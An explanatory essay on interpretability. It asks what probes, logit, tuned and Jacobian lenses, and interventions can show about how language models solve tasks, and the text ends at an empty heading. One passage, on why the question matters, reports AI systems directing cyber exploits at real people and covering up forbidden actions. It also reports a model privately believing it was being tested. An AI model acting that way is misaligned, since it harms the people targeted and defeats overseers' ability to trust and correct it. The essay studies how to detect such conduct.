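# Can a Model's Hidden Layers Show How It Solves a Task?

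## What would it mean to know how a model solves a task?

A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, and a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The hidden layers, often dozens of them, are the stages of calculation between the input text and the prediction. Engineers can print out every number in these layers, but nothing labels what the numbers represent. As Davies and Khakzar note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), researchers know a network's parameters and its sequence of operations, but this doesn't tell them what it has learned or what functions it performs.

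Interpretability researchers try to label what happens inside a model. Davies and Khakzar divide this work into two kinds. Semantic interpretation covers which concepts a network's internal numbers represent, and algorithmic interpretation covers what operations the network carries out on them. It is easy to mistake evidence of the first kind for evidence of the second. For example, a researcher might find the concept "France" inside a model that has just named the French capital, and conclude that the model worked out the country and then looked up its capital. That may be true, but finding the concept does not establish it. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how these models work.

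### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, it keeps a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Layers also contain attention, a mechanism that carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so a word near the start of a question can affect the prediction at its end.

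A hidden representation is the vector that a model holds at one layer and one token position while it processes an input. A model with 60 layers that reads a 12-token question therefore produces 720 hidden representations before it starts to answer. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. Later layers transform it, and the model multiplies the last layer's vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

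These vectors often hold more than the task needs. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model retrieves both basketball and Chicago, before any word has indicated that the topic will be sport. Because the model can't yet determine which facts will be relevant, it retrieves many, and later positions use the relevant ones. Finding Chicago in the vector is therefore not evidence that it contributes to the answer.

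### Strategy, behaviour and knowledge

The prompt "The capital of the country that makes champagne is" poses a two-hop question. It joins two facts (champagne comes from France, and the capital of France is Paris) through a middle item that the prompt never states. This middle item, France, is usually called the bridge entity.

Model A infers France from champagne, then uses France to look up the capital. Model B links champagne directly to Paris, perhaps because the words "champagne", "capital" and "Paris" often appeared together in its training text. France is also active inside Model B because it is associated with champagne, but the answer doesn't depend on it. Both models answer Paris, and a researcher who inspects their hidden representations will find France in both.

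On this prompt the two models have the same behaviour, meaning they give the same answer. They may also have the same knowledge, the facts a model can supply. If asked directly, each might correctly say where champagne comes from and what the capital of France is. But they differ in strategy, the procedure by which a model gets from input to answer, including the intermediate quantities it computes and relies on. Model A uses France as an intermediate step, while Model B takes a shortcut, a route to the right answer that skips this step.

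A model can also have the strategy without the knowledge. Suppose Model A had never learned where champagne is made. It would probably get the champagne question wrong, and a search for France in its hidden layers might find nothing, yet it could still use the two-step route to go from Parmesan to Italy to Rome. Someone who saw only the champagne result could easily report that the model lacks the procedure, when it only lacks a fact.

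Davies and Khakzar borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who described information-processing systems at three levels: the goal, meaning which inputs should produce which outputs; the representations and algorithm that achieve it; and the physical or software medium that runs the algorithm. Models A and B turn the same sentence into the same word, and they could have identical architectures and run on identical hardware. They differ only at the middle level, in their representations and algorithms.

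More questions could help tell the two models apart, to some extent. Model B needs one association for the language of the country that makes champagne and another for its currency, so gaps in its answers would be some evidence of how it works. But the philosopher Cameron Yetman argues in *Representation in large language models* (2025) that no behaviour is diagnostic on its own. In Yetman's example, a driver called Maha is on a memorised route home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, from a starting point she has never used for that trip. She arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. If she had come home alone, she could still have had a good map but met a closed road. Yetman does allow that success on truly unfamiliar inputs can make rote memory a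 very implausible explanation, but this still leaves more than one possible strategy.

### Representing something and looking it up

Philosophers have discussed a version of this contrast for decades. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table, and John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but converses in it by following instructions. Both asked whether such a system understands anything. Yetman asks the more basic question of whether language models work like that at all. A look-up table stores an output for each input and retrieves it when given that input. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, whereas a system that represents the numbers and has a rule for combining them can calculate the answer.

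What does it take to represent something? Yetman offers four conditions that are together sufficient. An internal state R of a system represents a feature z if R carries information about z, if the system can exploit that information, if exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and if R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Information" has its technical sense here:

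I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z before R is known, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If a set of questions is spread evenly over eight countries, the uncertainty about the country is three bits. If knowing R narrows the possibilities to two equally likely countries, one bit of uncertainty remains, so R carries two bits of information about the country.

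Any amount of information above zero meets the information condition, so the condition excludes very little. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map does not represent the ink, because nothing a driver does with the map has anything to do with ink. The champagne question is a roughly similar case, because Model B carries information about France but does not use it to answer.

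Yetman's conditions fit this question only roughly, because they cover behaviour related to France in general. Model B may use information about France elsewhere, say when someone asks which language the French speak, so by these conditions it could represent France and still not use that information here. Yetman prefers this general notion to a rival proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, which ties each representation to a task. That preference is reasonable for explaining what a system can do across many situations. But a claim about strategy is about a particular task, so there we should ask whether the model uses the information in that task.

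Both models look things up, but Model A's second look-up (France to Paris) takes the result of its first (champagne to France) as its input. This affects how much a model must store. With 200 products from 50 countries and five questions about each country, direct association takes 1,000 entries. The two-step route takes 200 entries for the products and 250 for the countries, and a model that uses it can answer all five questions about a new product once it learns which of these countries the product comes from.

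Ruling out Model B does not establish Model A, because other strategies are possible. Some critics describe language models as approximate look-up tables, which sort a new input into a bucket with similar ones and return the bucket's answer. Yetman replies that sorting inputs by shared features already involves representing those features. That is a fair reply, but if a bucket holds champagne, Camembert and Bordeaux and returns Paris for all of them, it is hard to say whether the bucket represents France. Nanda raises a similar possibility for the champagne prompt itself: a model might register a general "Frenchness" and, in parallel, that the answer should be a capital city, and add the two to get Paris. The model would then take no step from country to capital. Nanda thinks this is an unlikely explanation of Anthropic's results.

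### Reading and changing hidden representations

Researchers read hidden representations in two main ways. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property, such as which country a question concerns, from the vectors alone. If the probe predicts well on questions it was not trained on, the property is decodable, meaning that researchers can recover it from the vectors whether or not the model uses it.

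A lens projects a hidden representation onto the model's own vocabulary and produces a ranked list of words. It needs no labelled examples of countries. For the champagne prompt, "France" might appear near the top of the list at some middle layer. Nanda considers Anthropic's lens a tool for finding a model's variables, but one that by itself reveals little about how the model computes them.

In an intervention, researchers deliberately change a hidden representation while the model runs to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component or a direction from the representation, activation patching replaces part of it with the corresponding part from another input, and steering adds a chosen direction. For example, Gurnee and colleagues had a model complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its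 answer changed from 8 to 6.

### Five claims of rising strength

"The model uses France to find the capital" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. Here are the meanings for the champagne prompt, from weakest to strongest.

1. The information is decodable. A probe or a lens recovers France from the hidden representations. This is true of Model A and Model B alike.

2. Changing it changes the output. An edit to the part of the representation that carries France makes Paris less likely. This can be true of Model B too. A large enough edit upsets almost any answer, and if the directions for France and Paris overlap, an edit to France is partly an edit to Paris.

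3. It plays the role of the named variable. Put Italy in the place of France and the answer becomes Rome; put Japan there and it becomes Tokyo. A comparable edit with no country in it has no such effect. Information that passes this test is causally used: changing it changes the answer in the way the proposed strategy predicts. Model B fails.

4. The proposed procedure accounts for the behaviour. A model can run the two-step route and the direct association side by side, with the association doing most of the work. Claim 4 requires that the steps occur in the proposed order and that they, rather than some parallel route, produce the answer.

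5. It does so across a stated range of inputs. Champagne is famous, and a model may treat it as a special case. The researcher has to name the range, perhaps food and drink from forty countries in several wordings, and show that the account holds throughout it.

The lower part of this ordering follows Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply to language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Pearl, a computer scientist, ranked three questions: whether A correlates with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence that answers one question is not enough to answer the next. The paper's example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute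 it. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the edit has an effect under the conditions tested, but this does not show that the researchers have found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will survive new kinds of attack. An experiment that supports claim 2 above therefore leaves claims 4 and 5 open.

It is easiest to overstate a result in the step from claim 2 to claim 3. Eftekharizadeh (2026) summarises the problem in *What Would Falsify It?* as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". The experiments gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The hint pulled answers strongly towards that option, and the experiments tested whether a model's later explanation of its answer drew on the hint. In the most favourable case, editing the direction that encoded the hint had a clear effect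 on the explanation stage. But editing a second direction, fitted by the same procedure with the hint labels scrambled, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect. Most of the hint's apparent influence therefore did not depend on the hint's identity. A control for claim 3 must remove the named variable and keep as much else as possible the same.

An edit that changes nothing needs equally careful interpretation. Eftekharizadeh allows only the verdict "not established", because the information may act through another direction or another part of the network. If a researcher swaps France for Italy and the model still answers Paris, the model may be Model B, or the edit may have missed the information the model uses. Yetman also points out that when either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, disabling one changes nothing, even though the model was using it.

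### Why the question has become practical

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and reading it is a natural first step in finding out how a model reached an answer. But the chain of thought is becoming less dependable as a source. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic explained why the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6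 Sol's.

The other reason that bears on strategy is the need to investigate misconduct. AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey writes that investigations of such cases "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted".

An investigator in that position needs to know which of the five claims the evidence supports. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers examined the model with a method that turns hidden representations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers also checked their case studies with independent methods, which was necessary because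 nothing in the autoencoders' training explicitly rewards faithful explanations. The statement that the word "test" can be read from the model's representations is claim 1, but the statement that the model behaved well because it took the situation for a test is at least claim 3.

Investigations also concern single events, which puts them on the top rung of Pearl's ladder. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Yetman is more hopeful because an investigator can rerun a model on the same input with one thing changed, which is impossible with a burnt-down house. Rerunning the input is the easy part. The investigator must also know that the change removed the idea of a test and nothing else, which depends on having read the hidden representation correctly.

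## What does it show that a probe can read something from a hidden layer?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether France is decodable from a model while it works on the champagne question. The researcher writes a large set of similar questions about products from eight countries and runs the model on each. At a chosen layer and token position, say layer 20 and the last token of the question, they save the hidden representation h and label it with the correct country. They then train a probe on these labeled representations without changing the model's weights.

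The simplest common choice is the linear probe, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define as

p = softmax(Ah + b)

A is a table of weights with one row per country, and b holds one extra number per country. To score France, the probe multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in the France row, adds up the results, and adds France's number from b. Softmax turns the eight scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts A and b to raise the probability of the correct country. If h has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 8 × 4,096 + 8 = 32,776 adjustable numbers.

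### Why a perfect fit means little

That is a great deal of freedom. Take an even simpler probe, which only separates France from everything else, and give it 1,000 training questions. It has one weight vector w, and it answers "France" when the weighted sum w · h is positive. Write the 1,000 representations as the rows of a matrix H, and the labels as a column y of +1s and −1s. A probe that fits every label exactly is a solution of

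Hw = y

This is a system of 1,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. If none of the representations is a weighted sum of the others, the system has a solution for every possible y. So even if the researcher labeled the questions by tossing a coin, some linear probe would get all 1,000 right.

A probe's accuracy is evidence about the model only when it is measured on held-out questions, which the probe never saw in training. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the same probe would be right about half the time on new questions. Even with held-out questions, the probe can memorise that champagne goes with France if champagne appears in both the training and test sets in different wordings. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, avoided this by making sure that no word tied to a property appeared in both sets.

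High held-out accuracy doesn't establish that the model worked out the country. The probe may have learned to work it out itself, or the country may be easy to read from the words of the question. The probe may also have picked up something that only correlates with the country, such as a phrasing common in the French questions.

### When the probe does the work

A hidden representation often still identifies the word at its position. A flexible enough probe can use the word's identity to learn from the researcher's labels which products go with which countries, even if the model never made that link.

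Hewitt and Liang measured this risk with control tasks. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "love" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

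A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could learn almost any labelling of the words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

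Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that the best possible solution to a control task is pure memorisation, so a researcher who maximises selectivity ends up choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since it is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), researchers used prompts to extract the tags. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although their other experiments suggested that it was selective. They questioned the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, since the representations may help too. In any case, a low selectivity score is a reason to be cautious about the probe and does not establish anything about the model.

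Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort of reaching it. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

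L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next portion of labels | their representations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe after round i. A label to which the probe gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label to which it gave 1/1,024 costs ten. When the representations have a clear structure, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the code is short. When the probe has to memorise, the code is long, however good the final accuracy.

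Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's word layer, which represents each word without using the rest of the sentence. Encoding the labels without a probe would take more than 5,000 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
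| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing only the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, but their code lengths still differed clearly.

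Researchers can separate the contributions of probe and model more directly in an artificial setting. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer on a million small programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each example gave the starting grid, the final grid and the actions, but not the grids in between. They then trained probes to read the in-between states, such as the robot's position and direction, from the model's representations. A successful probe might only be recovering the list of actions and computing the states itself. To test for this, Jin and Rinard invented a second world in which the actions have swapped meanings, so that "turn right" turns the robot left, and trained new probes to read that world's states from the same model. If the probes compute the states entirely by themselves, both worlds' states should be equally hard to read, so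 any advantage for the original world must come from what the model learned.

The probe had an advantage in every comparison, but it was much smaller than the raw scores suggest. After six to ten actions, the length of the training programs, the largest probe was right about 51% of the time, an advantage of about 15 points over the swapped world. For shorter and longer sequences, its accuracy was higher, about 58%, but its advantage was only about 7 points. These differences show that the model contributed something, but they don't measure how much it knows, because a probe for the swapped world can also use the true states wherever the two worlds agree. The method also needs a world whose rules researchers can rewrite. Jin and Rinard point out that this is difficult with English, since it is hard to say what English text would look like if "dog" were not a noun.

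### Signals already present in the input

Even a probe that memorises nothing may read information that was present before the model processed the input. For example, the vector for "Camembert" at the first layer may already resemble the vectors for other French things. A researcher can check for this by training the same probe on the input vectors alone (an input-only baseline) or on the layers of a network with random weights (an untrained baseline).

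A probe can score well even on a layer with random weights. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word layer and randomized all the weights above it. In a second set of part-of-speech experiments, a probe scored 91.3% on the word layer, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained layer. About two thirds of the improvement over the word layer therefore required no training above that layer. Random weights still mix in information from neighbouring words, which the probe can learn to use. The two networks differed more clearly in code length, which was 294 kilobits for the random layer and 192 for the trained one.

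Pimentel and colleagues ran an input-only comparison in eleven languages, probing both BERT, an early transformer, and fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of the sentence. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. FastText reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT to 0.23, so BERT's use of context accounted for only 0.16 bits. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On naming the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT did better in all eleven, but its largest gain over fastText was only about 12% of the initial uncertainty. Readers shown only BERT's probe accuracy would have credited its layers with knowledge that fastText's word vectors supply nearly as well.

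Subtracting the baseline's score can also hide something. Suppose the wording of a question narrows eight countries to four, and a hidden layer narrows the eight to a different four, with two in common. Each carries one bit, so the difference between them is zero, even though together they leave only two countries. *Conditional probing* (2021) solves this by training one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B together with the hidden representation h:

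gain = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, h)

Y is the property, and H is the uncertainty about Y that remains with the best probe of the chosen kind. In this example, the layer gives a gain of one bit over the wording alone.

### Can a layer add information at all?

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more fundamental objection. A hidden representation is calculated from the input, and calculation can't create information about anything. If T is the property, S the sentence and R the representations that a layer computes from it, then

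I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

By the data-processing inequality, a layer's representations cannot contain more information about a linguistic property than the sentence itself does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same representations, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they contain just as much. A perfect probe would then do equally well at every layer, and its score would reflect the language rather than the model. Pimentel and colleagues conclude, contrary to Hewitt and Liang, that researchers who want to measure this information should use the most powerful probe available, because any real probe gives only a lower estimate of it.

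The mathematics is right, but Shannon information is the wrong measure for a question about strategy. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. They contain a great deal of Shannon information about the enemy's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them. The paper therefore defines information relative to what a limited reader can compute, so decrypting a message creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

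In Model A, which goes from champagne to France to Paris, the word "champagne" already determines the country, so the first look-up adds no information in Shannon's sense. It puts the country into a form that the second look-up can use, and that form is the same for Camembert and Bordeaux. If a linear probe finds France at layer 20 but not at layer 1, that is evidence that the country has become easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that earlier probing work can reasonably be read as measuring ease of extraction, and they call for a more rigorous definition of it. Code length is one attempt at such a definition.

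Whether a linear probe can read a property from a hidden layer depends on how the researcher defines the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes an experiment on a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, but the conversion is not linear. A researcher who tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the model kept no clear record of the board, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

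### Reading a correlated property

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined the common claim that a model has separate internal representations for different types of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 40 layers, 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. The first tests deduction, or applying rules to reach a certain conclusion. The second is a set of science questions used to represent induction, or generalising from examples. The third tests abduction, or choosing the best explanation for some observations. A linear probe on the last input token at layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out questions.

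But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, and the benchmarks differ in vocabulary, subject matter and layout. For example, the abduction questions offer two answers and the others offer four. A probe could therefore also score 100% by recognising only the benchmark. When the researchers trained a probe to identify the benchmark, it scored 100%. They then used a regression to predict each hidden representation from its benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. After they subtracted these predictions from the representations, a new probe identified the type of reasoning about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

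The fall to chance doesn't settle whether Qwen3-14B has separate kinds of reasoning. In this dataset, benchmarks and types of reasoning match one to one, so subtracting everything that the benchmark predicts also subtracts everything that the type of reasoning predicts. Accuracy would have fallen much the same way even if the model had a real internal code for deduction. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they leave the narrower test of subtracting only the number of options and the response length for later work. The number of options can't fully explain the original 100% accuracy, since a probe restricted to the two benchmarks with four options was still almost perfect. The experiment does show that the original accuracy was no evidence for separate kinds of reasoning. Testing whether the model has them would require questions of all three types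 in the same format and on the same subjects.

Measuring selectivity would not have revealed this problem. If each question had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new questions better than chance, so accuracy on the control task would be about 33% and selectivity would be high, at about 67 points. A control task rules out only the shortcuts it was built to imitate, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

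A control can test whether a probe relies on one particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so position alone does not explain their scores. The average margin was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

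### Properties that the task does not need

A probe can pass all these checks and still find information that is irrelevant to the model's task. Ravichander and colleagues showed this in 2020 with recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer) trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version trained only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. A comparison version trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Probes then identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy from the first version and 82.9% from the second, where guessing gives 50%.

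Much of this came from the networks' starting word vectors, which already encoded tense from their own earlier training. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was again almost the same for both versions. In another experiment, networks had to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but probes could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information. Testing whether a model uses the information a probe can decode requires an intervention.

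If probe scores reflected what models rely on, they should at least help predict which models do well. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this for grammar in 32 open-weight transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe to recover a sentence's parse tree, the diagram of which words depend on which. The best known is trained to find a linear transformation under which the squared distance between two words' representations matches the number of steps between them in the tree. They measured performance separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model succeeds if it assigns the grammatical one the higher probability.

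None of the three probes was a statistically significant predictor of overall BLiMP accuracy across the 32 models. The best one explained about 5% of the variation between models, after adjustment for sample size. Only one of the benchmark's 13 grammatical phenomena, anaphor agreement, had a significant relationship with a syntax probe. Anaphor agreement is the rule that makes "herself" rather than "himself" the right word after "Mary saw". Agarwal and colleagues are cautious even about that result, because a control probe trained on word meaning instead of syntax also predicted performance on one phenomenon.

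They found little connection at the level of single sentences either. When a model picks the verb form that agrees with the subject, a probe should presumably find the link between the two words. But in three of the four difficult test sets they examined, the probe's success coincided with the model's only 40 to 60% of the time for most models.

The models may still use syntax. Thirty-two models are a small sample for detecting a modest correlation, and the probes looked for one kind of parse tree, encoded linearly. A model could rely on grammatical structure in some other form. But a researcher who ranked these models by how well a probe recovers parse trees would have learned almost nothing about which of them handle grammar best.

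## What does it show when a hidden state is translated into words?

A probe finds only what a researcher has thought to look for. Someone who trains a probe for countries won't learn from it that the model also represented wine regions. With a lens, the researcher can read the top of a ranked list of words without guessing in advance what will be there. But the words depend on the formula used to translate the hidden state, and the three best-known formulas often give different words for the same hidden state.

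### Three formulas

At the final layer, a model converts its vector f into a probability for every token:

p = softmax(W norm(f))

The norm step rescales the vector to a standard size. W is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. A token scores highly when its row and the vector point in similar directions.

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step to the vector h from an earlier layer:

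logit lens = softmax(W norm(h))

The logit lens has some basis because layers only add to the residual stream, so f equals h plus everything the later layers add. The lens leaves out those additions and gives the model's prediction as if it had stopped at h. This works well near the end of the network, but earlier on, the model may store France in a direction that W does not map to "France". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the lens to a two-hop question for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the intermediate step "Mars" to reach the answer "red". Both words appeared in the upper layers, but in the lower 58% of the network the lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

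The tuned lens, from 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens = softmax(W norm(Ah + b))

Researchers run a large amount of text through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and adjust the matrix A and the vector b until the lens's probabilities q are as close as possible to the model's final probabilities p. They usually measure the gap with the KL divergence, the sum over all tokens in the vocabulary of p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q are equal.

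Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It starts from a small change δ to the vector h at token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector f at that position and at later positions t′. If δ is small enough, the shift is nearly proportional to it:

change in f(t′) ≈ [∂f(t′)/∂h(t)] δ

The term in brackets is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in f changes per unit of change in each number in h. On a single prompt, it mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is doing with that concept in that prompt. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the table over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

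J = average of ∂f(t′)/∂h(t) over all passages, all t and all t′ ≥ t

J-lens = softmax(W norm(Jh))

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, this is the logit lens. Averaging over later positions matters because a model often represents a concept well before the word for it is a likely output. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda points out that "basketball" is unlikely to come straight after "Michael Jordan" but quite likely to come up later. In Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

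The averaging also favours some concepts over others. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that in several open models the lens picks out features that change slowly across the text and strongly affect the output. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), most of the lens's signal comes from effects on nearby tokens and from a few positions that carry concepts, while the remaining position pairs act as noise. The lens is therefore poorly suited to finding a quantity that a model computes, uses once and is unlikely to mention.

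### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

A simple example shows why the training target matters. Let m be the strength of Mars in a hidden representation, either 0 (absent) or 1 (present). Suppose that the later layers replace Mars with red once m passes a threshold:

final score for Mars = m − s(m)

final score for red = s(m)

Here s(m) is 0 when m is below ½ and 1 when it is above. A lens trained to predict the final layer finds the best straight-line fit to the final scores. The score for Mars ends at 0 whether m is 0 or 1, while the score for red rises from 0 to 1 with m, so the lens translates Mars into red. The Jacobian instead measures the slope at each point. Because s is flat at m = 0 and m = 1, a tiny increase in m raises the score for Mars by the same amount and doesn't change the score for red, so the Jacobian translates Mars into Mars.

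Real layers do not switch so cleanly, and a Jacobian can pick up some of the answer too. But Nanda prefers Jacobians to regression for essentially this reason, arguing that an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger the later computation, whereas a regression captures everything that usually follows from a concept.

On the Mars question, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens uses early signals of what kind of word is coming, here a colour, and gives the most likely word of that kind. If so, "red" at that depth doesn't show that the model has worked out the answer. In the first third of the network, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input, so its readouts there look more sensible than the logit lens's but contain hardly any more information about the hidden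 representation.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, including two-hop questions, arithmetic, rhyme and misspelled words. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two sets where the researchers read the vector at a full stop or a line break. When the researchers instead scored the lenses on predicting the model's next token, the tuned lens was best and the J-lens worst.

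### What a word in the readout means

Suppose "France" tops the J-lens readout for the champagne question. Then, on average over ordinary text, strengthening what is in this vector would make the model more likely to say "France", now or later. That is good evidence that France can be decoded from the vector, but not that the model is using it to answer this question, because the average comes from other texts.

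The strongest word in a readout may be irrelevant to the task. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word at many layers, although copying the sentence doesn't require it. In another experiment, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether the model was naming the language of a passage or continuing the passage, but replacing it with "French" inside the model changed the output only when the model was naming the language.

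A readout also includes words that are only close to the right one. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", the J-lens gave "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Someone looking for "submarine" would find it in that list and could easily invent an explanation for it. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show whether or how the model relates them.

In GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, commas and other common tokens can rank highly whatever the model is processing. This is because part of each token's score is a constant that doesn't depend on the input, and this constant has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of how often the token occurs in text. A researcher can check for this effect by running the lens on unrelated prompts and seeing whether the same tokens come up.

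### What a missing word means

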